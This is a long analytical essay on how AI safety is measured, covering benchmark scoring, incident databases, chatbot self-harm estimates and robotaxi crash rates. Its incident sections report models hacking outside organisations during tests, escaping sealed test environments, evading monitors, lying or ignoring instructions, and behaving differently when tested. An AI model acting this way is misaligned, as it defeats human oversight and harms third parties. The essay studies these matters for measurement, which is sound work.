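The scoring is narrow too. In 166 benchmarks (79 per cent), the main or only result is a pass-fail rate. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their grades, such as an industry standard. And 143 send the model a single message and grade its reply, although people usually have longer conversations with chatbots.

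A pass rate also ignores how often people make the request in question. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

estimated frequency of harmful answers = (1 − refusal rate) × share of all queries that make such a request.

They take refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies, and the frequency of requests from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges between people and chatbots. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, refused 80.6 per cent of the benchmark's prompts for sexual content and 84.8 per cent of those on violence and extremism. Those scores look much alike. But sexual content made up 5.93 per cent of WildChat queries, and violence and extremism 0.79 per cent. In a million queries, we would therefore expect

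- 59,300 requests for sexual content, of which the model answers 19.4 per cent, or about 11,500
- 7,900 requests concerning violence or extremism, of which it answers 15.2 per cent, or about 1,200.

The estimates are almost ten times apart, mainly because one kind of request is seven and a half times as common as the other. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. A table in the main text has the refusal rates of the two categories the wrong way round.)

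The correction can also change which of two models looks safer. The table below applies it to two other models in Yu and colleagues' data, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3 8B.

| | Requests per million queries | Opus: refusal rate | Opus: requests answered | Llama: refusal rate | Llama: requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 59,300 | 68.8% | 18,502 | 80.2% | 11,741 |
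| Violence and extremism | 7,900 | 82.8% | 1,359 | 79.3% | 1,635 |
| Hate and toxicity | 1,400 | 91.0% | 126 | 82.2% | 249 |
| Self-harm | 500 | 97.8% | 11 | 90.0% | 50 |
| Average or total | 69,100 | 85.1% | 19,998 | 82.9% | 13,675 |

Opus has the better average refusal rate and wins three of the four categories, but it would answer almost 50% more harmful requests than Llama because it does worst on sexual content, the most common category. Whether that makes it less safe depends on severity. Llama would answer 438 more requests about violence, hate or self-harm, and Opus would answer 6,761 more for sexual content. Opus would be safer overall if an answer in one of the three rarer categories did, on average, more than about 15 times as much damage as a sexual one. Many people would accept that ratio, but an average refusal rate doesn't account for severity.

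The estimates are rough. WildChat's users are not typical of all chatbot users, and requests labeled sexual in WildChat may be milder than the benchmark's sexual prompts. Real requests may also be easier or harder to refuse than test prompts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the sampling biases and say they are not trying to estimate risk precisely. Their more modest claim, that even crude usage figures can change how we read a benchmark, seems right.

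### The same answers under five scorers

Yu and colleagues compared benchmarks mainly by their designs. Khan and Hadfield-Menell instead ran five popular benchmarks, all of which take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI companies, so one might expect them to agree. The researchers separated each benchmark into its set of prompts and its scorer, meaning the judge together with its rubric and scale. They then graded the answers to each set of prompts with each scorer, which gave 25 combinations.

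They tested 13 models that anyone can download. Four were ordinary chat models, three were versions altered to stop them refusing, and six had further training, some of it for specialised fields such as finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded that same answer, so any difference between scorers came from the grading. The results for prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, show how large the difference can be.

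| Scorer taken from | What the scorer looks for | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any degree of answer to the question | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | An answer that is specific and convincing | about 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A high degree of compliance with a request that breaks policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

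A company could thus report a fall from 35 to 12 per cent by changing only the scorer. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer labelled nearly every answer unsafe, which made it of little use for comparing models, so the researchers left it out of their rankings.

Across all the combinations, the choice of scorer seemed to matter more than the choice of prompts. The median standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed and 9.9 points when the prompts changed. But the scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. Scorers with a strict cut-off, such as JailbreakBench's, gave more consistent results across sets of prompts.

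Changing the scorer did not shift every model's score equally, so the ranking changed too, mostly in the middle. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the models altered to stop refusing were always among the four least safe. But one finance model could gain or lose nine places depending on the combination of prompts and scorer. Benchmarks can therefore identify a very unsafe model, but a buyer choosing between two mid-ranked models, which is probably the more common decision, should not rely on a single benchmark.

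The agreement also depends on the kind of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested this with a method that Donald Campbell, of Campbell's law, and Donald Fiske published in 1959. Two benchmarks that both measure privacy should rank models on privacy in a similar order. Those two rankings should also match more closely than a single benchmark's rankings on privacy and on another harm, such as fraud. Otherwise the rankings depend more on the benchmark than on the harm it is supposed to measure.

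Four of the ten categories passed, all by tiny margins: fraud, adult content, physical harm and economic harm. Fraud did best, with a correlation of 0.84 between benchmarks against 0.81 with other harms within a benchmark. Illegal activity, malware and financial advice narrowly failed. Hate and violence (0.39 against 0.72), political campaigning (0.37 against 0.76) and privacy (0.29 against 0.69) failed badly.

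The high correlations within a benchmark suggest that a model that helps with one kind of harm usually helps with most kinds, so separate scores for fraud and malware largely measure the same tendency. Privacy and politics are different because the scorers disagree about what counts as harm. If a user asks how criminals exploit data breaches to find private information, some scorers count an explanation as unsafe, and others do so only if it includes usable steps. Two reputable benchmarks could therefore give different answers about whether AI has become safer for privacy, and more data would not resolve the difference.

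Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by their labels and call this part of their work exploratory. Their models were also small by current standards. But many published scores come from similar scorers, and the difference between 97 and 12 per cent on identical answers is too large to attribute to the choice of models.

### The gap between tests and real use

Even with a perfect scorer, a benchmark would measure only answers to test prompts. The industry developers Li and colleagues interviewed did not use published benchmarks to evaluate their own companies' products. They relied on internal tests, user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. Four of the five interviewees had never updated their benchmarks after publication and had no plans to. The fifth gave his an expiry date because he expected any published prompt to end up in developers'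 training data. Five people recruited mainly through professional contacts can't represent the industry, but having published benchmarks themselves, they had more reason than most to think well of benchmarks.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two studies as evidence that test scores fail to predict behaviour in use. In one, researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. This is good evidence that ordinary benchmarks can miss a serious change, since the researchers compared models before and after a single alteration. But they found the errors in experiments, so a better test could presumably catch them before release.

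The other study, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, Miller and colleagues, 2025), concerns a telephone agent that gives patients information and follows up on their care but doesn't diagnose. The agent's maker, Hippocratic AI, states that it hired 6,234 American clinicians to test it in 307,038 "test calls". Nurses and then doctors reviewed any call in which a clinician had flagged an error. Bengio and colleagues say that models with strong benchmark performance still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers "across more than 300,000 real interactions", which makes the test calls sound like patient care.

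The share of correct medical advice rose from about 80 per cent in the earliest version to 99.38 per cent in the fourth. These figures compare versions of one product, and the study's summary gives no benchmark score for comparison. The study therefore shows that mass testing by clinicians can find errors for a company to fix. It is weak evidence about the gap between benchmarks and real use, because the calls were themselves a test, though a much more realistic one than a list of prompts.

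*Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) distinguishes more than 500,000 test calls by clinicians from more than 115 million live interactions with patients. It reports that the live interactions revealed failures that curated data had missed. On a real call, the sound may be poor, the patient may hint at a problem without naming it, or the conversation may switch language halfway through. These difficulties are easy to believe, although the paper is a developer's account of a working system, and the developer has an interest in showing that its experience is hard to copy.

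How a model is used can affect its safety as much as who uses it. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on medical questions. When the models answered from memory, an average of 12.0 per cent of their answers contained a high-risk error. The rate fell to 2.6 per cent when the prompt included clean evidence. A hospital chatbot connected to reliable guidelines might therefore be much safer than its from-memory score suggests, though one connected to outdated documents might not be.

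The errors were also concentrated in a few questions. All 34 models got the worst question wrong, and 33 made a high-risk error on it. An average over all the questions would hide this, and switching models would not protect a hospital whose patients often raised that problem. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), which presents another medical benchmark, warns that a strong score on that benchmark is not enough to show that a model is safe in real clinical use.

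In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) argue that the gap is systematic. They collected 28 cases in which a system's measured performance did not translate into real benefits, such as programming assistants that scored well on coding tests but left security holes in nearly 40 per cent of their solutions. They trace the failures to three causes: measuring a convenient stand-in, measuring too soon, and averaging over people whom the system serves very differently. Their list is useful for anyone designing a test. But because they selected cases of failure, Geddes's objection applies, and the collection cannot show how often a good benchmark score carries over into practice.

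Some models can also distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently when tested. This problem affects realistic tests as well as crude ones.

### Tying benchmarks to deployment data

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that most of these faults can be fixed. As a demonstration, Yu and colleagues built a benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. They took the frequency of each problem from a national survey of young people and its severity from a clinical scale. Some test conversations ran over several messages, and in some the teenager disclosed the problem only indirectly or through role-play. The score reflected the quality of the response, including its empathy, so a model could not do well simply by refusing to talk.

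In scenarios about suicide attempts that led to injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both fell below the standard for a good response 12.5 per cent of the time. An ordinary benchmark would have given them the same score. But ChatGPT had an estimated 59 per cent of the relevant use and Claude 3 per cent. After weighting by usage, severity and how poor the responses were, the estimated potential harm from OpenAI's model was about 14 times that from Anthropic's. An equal improvement in both models would therefore prevent far more harm at OpenAI, which a regulator with limited time would want to know. It does not follow that a teenager would be safer with Claude.

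The correction is only as accurate as the usage data behind it. Yu and colleagues had to assume how often teenagers ask chatbots for such advice. Their automatic grader also agreed exactly with an expert on 77 per cent of 30 sampled items. They present the results as illustrations of possible exposure rather than counts of real harm.

The uncertainty grows as the chain of estimates gets longer. Another example starts from a model that reproduced copyrighted material in 0.6 per cent of attempts to make it do so. It multiplies that rate by rough figures for how often users make such attempts, how often an infringement leads to a lawsuit and what courts award, and arrives at a liability of about $10,000 a year for a service with 1,000 daily users. The awards considered ranged from about $345 to $2.9 million, a range so wide that a more accurate benchmark would barely improve the estimate.

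Only developers have good data on use, and they seldom publish it. Li and colleagues propose that standards bodies such as America's National Institute of Standards and Technology collect feedback on how companies use benchmarks and pass it to benchmark builders. They also want these builders to receive a steady supply of information from deployed systems, so that the builders know when to revise or retire a test. This would help more with harms that companies have noticed than with harms that neither the companies nor their users recognise.

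A benchmark fitted to American teenagers on three chatbots is a better guide to those teenagers' safety because it leaves everyone else out, but for the same reason it no longer measures the whole field. If each deployment had its own test, and the test changed whenever the deployment's users did, nobody could compare models across deployments or track one score over ten years.

One way to keep some of both is to hold the prompts and the scorer fixed, publish the failure rate for each category of harm, and let users weight the categories themselves. A benchmark whose prompts mirror real use would work less well, because at WildChat's rates a set of 1,000 prompts would contain, on average, 0.5 prompts about self-harm, too few to learn anything from. The developer of an app for teenagers could instead apply the app's own frequencies to the published failure rates. If 1 in 20 of the app's queries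 were requests about self-harm, the refusal rates given earlier would imply about 1,100 harmful answers of that kind per million queries from Claude 3 Opus and 5,000 from Llama 3 8B. The developer might then reasonably choose Claude 3 Opus, even though it looked worse for the general public.

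## Incident counts and harm per use

Incident counts are based on real events rather than answers to test prompts, so they can include harms that benchmark builders didn't think of. But a public database can include only reported incidents, so a change in reporting can look like a change in safety.

### How the two main databases work

Volunteers and human editors build the AI Incident Database. Anyone can send in a news article, a court filing or a social media post, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident. The definition covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, so nobody has to prove that the system was at fault. As of spring 2026, the database had received 5,866 submissions and held 1,460 incidents, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

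The other large source is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor is largely automatic. A news-tracking service supplies groups of articles about the same event, and language models label each group as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. At about the same time, the monitor listed 9,218 incidents, more than six times as many as the AI Incident Database, and 5,312 hazards.

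Part of that gap comes from double counting. The OECD monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so an event may get another entry when a lawsuit or a long feature appears months later. The monitor also counts a wide range of events as incidents, including job losses at Barclays, which cut its workforce by 5 per cent after AI had made some of its work more efficient. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged both sources with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, and removed duplicates and events without harm. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, fewer than the monitor alone had listed months earlier.

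The AI Incident Database's yearly totals, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, are not final, because editors keep adding incidents from earlier years. The database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, a pace of nearly 600 a year. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists them, and at least 47 are dated before 2026, one as early as 2020. At least 37 are from 2025, equal to about a tenth of that year's published total. In September the editors added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant whose arrest had been in the local news in 2022.

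Atherton, who edits the database, warns readers not to treat clusters of entries as a measure of how often harm occurred. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. After finding reports of fake videos around an election there, he searched back through the local press for earlier cases, which improved the archive but made the trend harder to interpret.

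A few people have always had this much influence on the total. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024, with Atherton alone submitting 23 per cent. The articles came mostly from American and British outlets, most often The Guardian.

The mix of incidents has changed too. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to sort the database's reports. By its count, systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of reported incidents, and the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. A hospital or a bus company may therefore learn very little about the systems it uses from a rise in the total.

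### The stages between a harm and an entry

Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, agreed to let an AI scribe transcribe her first appointment with a urologist. The scribe reportedly added to her medical record a false claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms. Her case is number 1695 in the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that a harm has to pass to reach the database.

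- Detection: someone has to notice the harm. A patient who never saw her record would not know about the false claim.
- Attribution: someone has to recognise that AI was involved. Green knew about the scribe because the clinic had asked for her consent. Otherwise she might reasonably have blamed the doctor.
- Recording: evidence has to survive. A line in a medical record does, but a remark by a voice assistant may not.
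- Disclosure: a person with the evidence has to report it. Green talked to ABC, Australia's public broadcaster.
- Capture: the database has to pick up the report. ABC's article dates from 14 August 2026 and the database listed it on 18 September.
- Scope: the event has to fit the database's definition, as a false claim about a patient's drug use does.

The losses multiply from stage to stage. If half of all such errors got through each one, only 1 in 64 would reach the database. Suppose that journalists then became interested in AI scribes, so that every recorded error was reported rather than half of them. The database would show twice as many incidents, though the scribes were making exactly as many errors as before. In general,

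recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share recorded.

The share of incidents recorded varies widely between kinds of harm. Mengesha and colleagues expect a database to include an American chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral, or a fatal crash that a regulator investigates, but to miss a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. In their example, nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that the databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over years, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking, are unlikely to appear.

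Even a break-in can go undetected. According to PBS, Anthropic searched the logs of more than 141,000 test runs in July 2026 and found that its models had hacked into three outside organisations. Two of the three had not known until Anthropic called them, according to the security company Adaptive Security. If Anthropic had not looked, or had not told anyone, these cases would probably have stopped at the first stage.

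Companies are often the only ones that can disclose incidents, but they seldom do. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings American securities law requires of the companies involved, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 per cent of them. In half of the incidents, the company's filings did not disclose that type of risk either before or afterwards. The filings covered the type of risk in 67 per cent of system failures but only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media, which is roughly what one would expect from a law written to protect investors.

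### How the count depends on who looks

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The observatory looks for cases in which AI systems escaped a user's control, lied or ignored instructions. It logged 306 cases in July 2026, up 93.67 per cent from 158 in June, according to 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*.

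If the reports were independent, a jump from 158 to 306 would be far too large to be chance. The cause is less clear. The observatory relies on users' posts on X, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026), and Eastern Eye reports that most of this year's cases came from software developers describing problems at work. The number could have doubled because agents became less obedient, because developers gave them more work, or because posting about disobedient agents became fashionable. News of agents breaking out of tests near the end of July may have encouraged such posts, but it came too late to explain most of the month's increase. The observatory believes its figures are too low, since a user has to notice an incident, recognise that it matters and write about it publicly. That is plausible, but even if the counts for both months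 are far too low, they could still exaggerate the change between them.

People with access to the developers' own records find far more incidents. In September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months. In each, a model had done something that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, such as bypassing its guardrails, escaping from a sealed test environment or trying to avoid a monitor. The figure comes from unnamed sources, who said it could still grow substantially.

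| Who counted | Where they looked | Period | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News articles and other submissions | Added May to July 2026 | 11 |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Users' posts on X | June and July 2026 | 464 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers | Internal tests and real use | "Recent months" before late September 2026 | Tens of thousands |

These three figures measure different things. The 11 entries are those Atherton grouped under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and they include crimes people committed with AI. The developers' figure includes failed attempts and tests in which staff tried to make the model misbehave. Most of the incidents have no known victim. Comparing the third figure with the first would suggest a disaster a thousand times larger, but much of the difference comes from where people looked and what they counted.

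The volume of testing explains much of the third figure. Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, according to Mills's sources. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs in one set of adversarial experiments, where the model could not complete the task without escaping. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents. A developer that ran twice as many tests would find twice as many incidents, even if its models were just as safe.

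People who agree on what happened can still disagree on how many incidents to count. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 separate actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models. The AI Incident Database lists the institute's report and three others under one number, 1633. The OECD monitor's single entry *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covers all of the observatory's cases for July, more than 300 of them.

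### What the law requires

Compulsory reporting could make incident counts less dependent on journalists and volunteers. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report them to the EU's AI Office. But nobody has a mandate to combine or publish these reports, and the legal definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

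California's frontier AI law requires only a handful of developers to report catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires the state to make the reports public, and neither would cover the false claim in Rebecca Green's medical record. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones. Regulators may soon know more about incidents, but outsiders will mostly still have to count news articles.

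### A study of 1,331 incidents involving children

Databases can still support useful research when researchers read the entries instead of only counting them. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents in which an AI system harmed someone under 18 or created a credible risk of doing so. They took 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC Repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

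The researchers coded each incident for the harm to an individual child, the harm to society and the main "failure mode", meaning what had most directly gone wrong. In one case, pupils at a Spanish school used an app to turn photographs of girls in their class into fake nudes. The researchers coded the individual harm as sexualisation and the failure as malicious use. In another, a weapons detector at an American school mistook a pupil's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the pupil. The researchers coded this as a loss of freedom caused by an unreliable system, and noted that nobody had checked the alarm before the police responded.

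To test the coding, Jiao and colleagues compared two people's independent codes for 150 of the incidents. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Alpha was 0.73 for types of harm and 0.67 for failure modes, both below the 0.80 that researchers conventionally require for firm conclusions. Agreement on whether to flag an incident for its plausible worst case was weaker still, at 0.58 on a related scale. They therefore treat everything that depends on failure modes as provisional.

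The most common individual harms were to dignity and identity (475 incidents) and to mental health (409). Sexualisation and sexual exploitation together made up a third of all incidents. The coders attributed 779 incidents (59 per cent) to how people had deployed, designed or governed a system, 297 to misuse, 196 (15 per cent) to technical failures of the model and 59 to the handling of private data.

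The split between deployment and technical failure is probably more reliable than the figure of 0.67 suggests. The coders had particular trouble distinguishing a breach of social norms from a breach of regulations, and improper use from malicious use. Each of these pairs falls within a single broad group, so confusing them would not move an incident from one group to another. A bigger worry is how the study defines the groups. Snap put a chatbot into an app popular with teenagers, and it discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The study counts this as a deployment failure, but it could equally be counted as a technical failure because the model gave answers unsuitable for a 13-year-old.

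Jiao and colleagues report that harm to an individual child often goes together with harm to society. This finding, too, depends heavily on the study's design, because they asked their coders to name a societal harm for every incident, and the coders did so for all but two. The pairings may still help show which harms occur together, but they cannot show how often a child's injury has wider effects.

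Jiao and colleagues did not compare benchmark scores with real harm, although their title suggests such a comparison. They scored no system on any benchmark and did not record which company had provided or deployed each one, so a reader would have to go back to the original reports to look up published scores. Their claim that a model can pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm is an argument rather than a finding. It is a good argument for the Spanish case, because that app did what its makers had built it to do. It is weaker for Snap, where a test with prompts from an imaginary 13-year-old might well have revealed the problem.

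The study also can't show whether AI is becoming more or less dangerous for children. Recorded incidents rose steeply after 2022, but so did the number of children using chatbots and the number of journalists writing about them.

### From a count to a rate

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for separating these influences. It starts with a precise *monitoring question* in four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and over what period. One of their questions is how many conversations there were each calendar year in which an American turned to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or acts, or failed to discourage them.

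The next step is to estimate total harm and exposure for two periods. The best source is direct measurement, such as the crash reports that operators of self-driving cars have to file. If direct measurements aren't available, an analyst combines partial sources or, as a last resort, asks experts for a plausible range. If the top of the range is more than a hundred times the bottom, the analyst should decline to give an estimate. This last rule is sensible, but most published trends in AI harm don't state what would have led their compilers to withhold an estimate.

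The trends in exposure and in the harm rate together place the harm in one of four categories.

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Response that the method suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent investigation, perhaps regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Continued monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protection for those still at risk |
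| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue as before |

If either trend is too uncertain or too flat to show a clear direction, the harm is *unclassifiable*. Cyberattacks and deepfake scams were both classified this way. Attackers do not disclose how often they try, and victims rarely report failed attempts, so nobody knows the exposure.

The researchers first searched incident databases for cases of self-harm. A language model found 2 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Because a few entries described whole populations of users, the model estimated that those 12 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. In the OECD monitor, matching entries rose from 8 to 77 over the same period. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles by hand, only 3 individual cases remained for 2025, up from 1 for 2024. The measured increase was therefore threefold,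 sixfold, almost tenfold or many thousandfold, depending on the database and how the researchers counted cases. They use such figures only as a lower bound.

### How the self-harm estimate works

To make the estimate, they took the 18 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users who live in the United States and scaled up to include other chatbots, using figures on web traffic. In January 2024, for example, ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users, about 25 million of them in the United States. ChatGPT had roughly three-quarters of the traffic, so the US total for all chatbots was 34 million.

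Mengesha and colleagues used two more figures from OpenAI. The company said in October 2025 that around 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also tested how often successive models gave undesirable responses in difficult conversations about suicide. From these tests, Mengesha and colleagues inferred that about 60 per cent of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October onwards.

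Adding up the months gives the following yearly totals.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harm rate | 60% | 33% |

Exposure tripled while harm grew by about two-thirds, so the trajectory is classed as "Mitigating." That label is a little too reassuring, because there were 1.6 million more bad responses than in the previous year.

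The yearly totals also don't show changes within 2025. Applying the same assumptions to a single week at each end of the two-year period gives a different result.

| | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users of chatbots in the US | 34 million | 243 million |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (0.15%) | 51,000 | 364,500 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 8% |
| Bad responses per week | 30,600 | 29,160 |

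By the end of 2025, the weekly number of bad responses was slightly below its starting level, although use had grown sevenfold. Total harm had risen until July and then dropped sharply. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a reversal within a period, so in this case it cannot distinguish a harm that is still growing from one that has already shrunk.

### Testing the assumptions

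The figure of 0.15 per cent is uncertain because OpenAI measured it for one company's users in the autumn of 2025, and the calculation applies it to every chatbot in every month since January 2024. The share was probably lower at first, since a December 2025 survey found that 32 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice as many as in 2024. If the share in 2024 was half as large, there were 2 million relevant conversations and 1.2 million bad responses that year, and harm more than tripled by 2025 instead of growing by two-thirds.

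The harm rate would not change, however. Harm and exposure both include the same factor of 0.15 per cent, which cancels when one is divided by the other, so the rate for 2024 is 60 per cent whatever the number of conversations. The estimate that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore depends almost entirely on scores from OpenAI's tests, weighted by how many people were using chatbots each month.

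The estimate relies on test results, so it has the same problems as benchmarks. OpenAI tested its own models and chose difficult conversations, so 60 per cent may be much too high for ordinary ones. It published some results only as graphs or relative improvements, and gave none for models older than GPT-4o. Models also tend to get worse in long conversations, and several of the deaths that led to lawsuits followed thousands of messages. If the newer models improved less in such conversations than on the test, the real rate fell by less than estimated.

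A less serious weakness is the assumption that other companies' chatbots improved along with ChatGPT. If these rivals had a third of the conversations in 2025 and had not improved at all, the overall rate of bad responses would have been 42 per cent instead of 33, or 5 million bad responses instead of 4 million. Even if every response from a rival had been bad, the overall rate would have been about 55 per cent, still below the 60 per cent of the year before. The overall rate therefore fell even under very pessimistic assumptions about the rivals in 2025, as long as they were no better than ChatGPT in 2024.

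To express the remaining uncertainty as probabilities, Mengesha and colleagues assumed with 95 per cent confidence that each harm figure was correct to within a factor of two and each exposure figure to within a factor of 1.5. The 4 million bad responses in 2025, for instance, could be between 2 million and 8 million. They then drew random values from these ranges many times and classified each draw. Of the draws, 58.6 per cent were Mitigating, 31.6 per cent Unclassifiable and 9.8 per cent Escalating. Excluding the Unclassifiable draws, the odds were about six to one that the rate had fallen.

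These probabilities are less exact than their decimal places suggest, because the factors of two and 1.5 are rough judgements. The computer also drew harm and exposure independently, although the researchers had calculated harm from exposure. An error in the number of conversations would therefore affect both and largely cancel in the rate, so the independent draws make the estimate look less certain than it should. The most important doubt about the calculation is that OpenAI's tests may misjudge real conversations in a way that favours newer models, and random draws around a central figure do not account for this.

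Every bad response also counts the same, whether the chatbot offered a suicidal teenager a platitude or helped write a farewell note. Many of the best-known deaths involved teenagers, and some involved companion apps, which have far fewer users than ChatGPT and behave differently. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analyzing each group separately. The average conversation could improve while conversations between 14-year-olds and a companion app got worse.

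### Incidents relative to usage

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried something similar for frontier AI as a whole. They built one index of recorded incidents and another of usage, then plotted the first divided by the second. This ratio bears directly on the claim that AI in general is becoming safer per use.

Each index combines several sources, so its trend might depend on a single unusual one. To check this, the researchers recalculated the ratio with one source left out at a time, and then with two left out. These tests protect well against one database that changed its rules or one company whose user figures were inflated, but not against an error that all the sources share. For example, a chatbot making up a court case was news in 2023 but routine by 2025. If journalists stopped writing about such errors, every news-based source would record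 a smaller share of them, and the ratio would fall even if chatbots were making up just as many cases per user as before.

The study's authors have differing commercial interests in its conclusions. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI, and others work for insurers such as QBE and Generali, the insurance broker Aon, and the developers Anthropic and OpenAI. An insurer benefits if customers think AI is dangerous enough to need cover but not too dangerous for anyone to offer it, which is roughly what the study argues. These interests do not make the ratio wrong. But the long list of authors adds less authority than it seems to, since only the lead author endorses all of the claims.

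Nor does the ratio say anything about severity, because a wrong refund and a wrongful death each count as one incident. What an insurer needs to know is the expected loss:

loss per use = incidents per use × average loss per incident.

Suppose incidents per use fell to a fifth of their former level. The loss per use would still rise if the average incident became more than five times as costly. Such an increase is plausible because incidents vary widely in cost. A chatbot that invents a refund policy might cost its owner a few hundred dollars, while a lawsuit over a death can cost millions.

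Trout and colleagues themselves think that the worst incidents are getting worse. They contrast the invented refund policies of 2022 with the wrongful death suits of 2025, and argue that agents' abilities are growing faster than their reliability. A comparison of a few notorious cases is much weaker evidence than a ratio with sensitivity tests, and growing use would produce more extreme cases even if the danger of each use stayed the same. But they also note that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments. A flaw in one of those models could cause losses for thousands of policyholders in the same week, and an insurer could not foresee such an event from a ratio calculated from years without one.

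## City records and fleet totals for robotaxis

Trout and colleagues had to build an index of AI use because nobody records it directly. Robotaxis, which are driverless taxis, are an exception. Their computers log every mile, and since 2021 their operators have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Police records show how often human drivers crash on the same streets.

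Nearly all the evidence concerns one company, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project. It opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and now also operates in Austin and Atlanta. It publishes its mileage for each city, although no national rule requires it to.

### How the human benchmark works

Robotaxi operators report a larger share of their crashes than human drivers do. Until June 2025, NHTSA required operators to report any physical contact, and one report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, and that the share is even higher for crashes that only damage property. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that cause an injury or set off an airbag, and compares them with a benchmark it builds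 from public records.

Waymo uses state data on police-reported crashes and the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven little so far.

A fair comparison between a robotaxi fleet and human drivers uses the rate of crashed vehicles rather than the rate of crashes, because a fleet's record includes every one of its vehicles that crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using 1.9 as the human rate would make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it was relative to human drivers.

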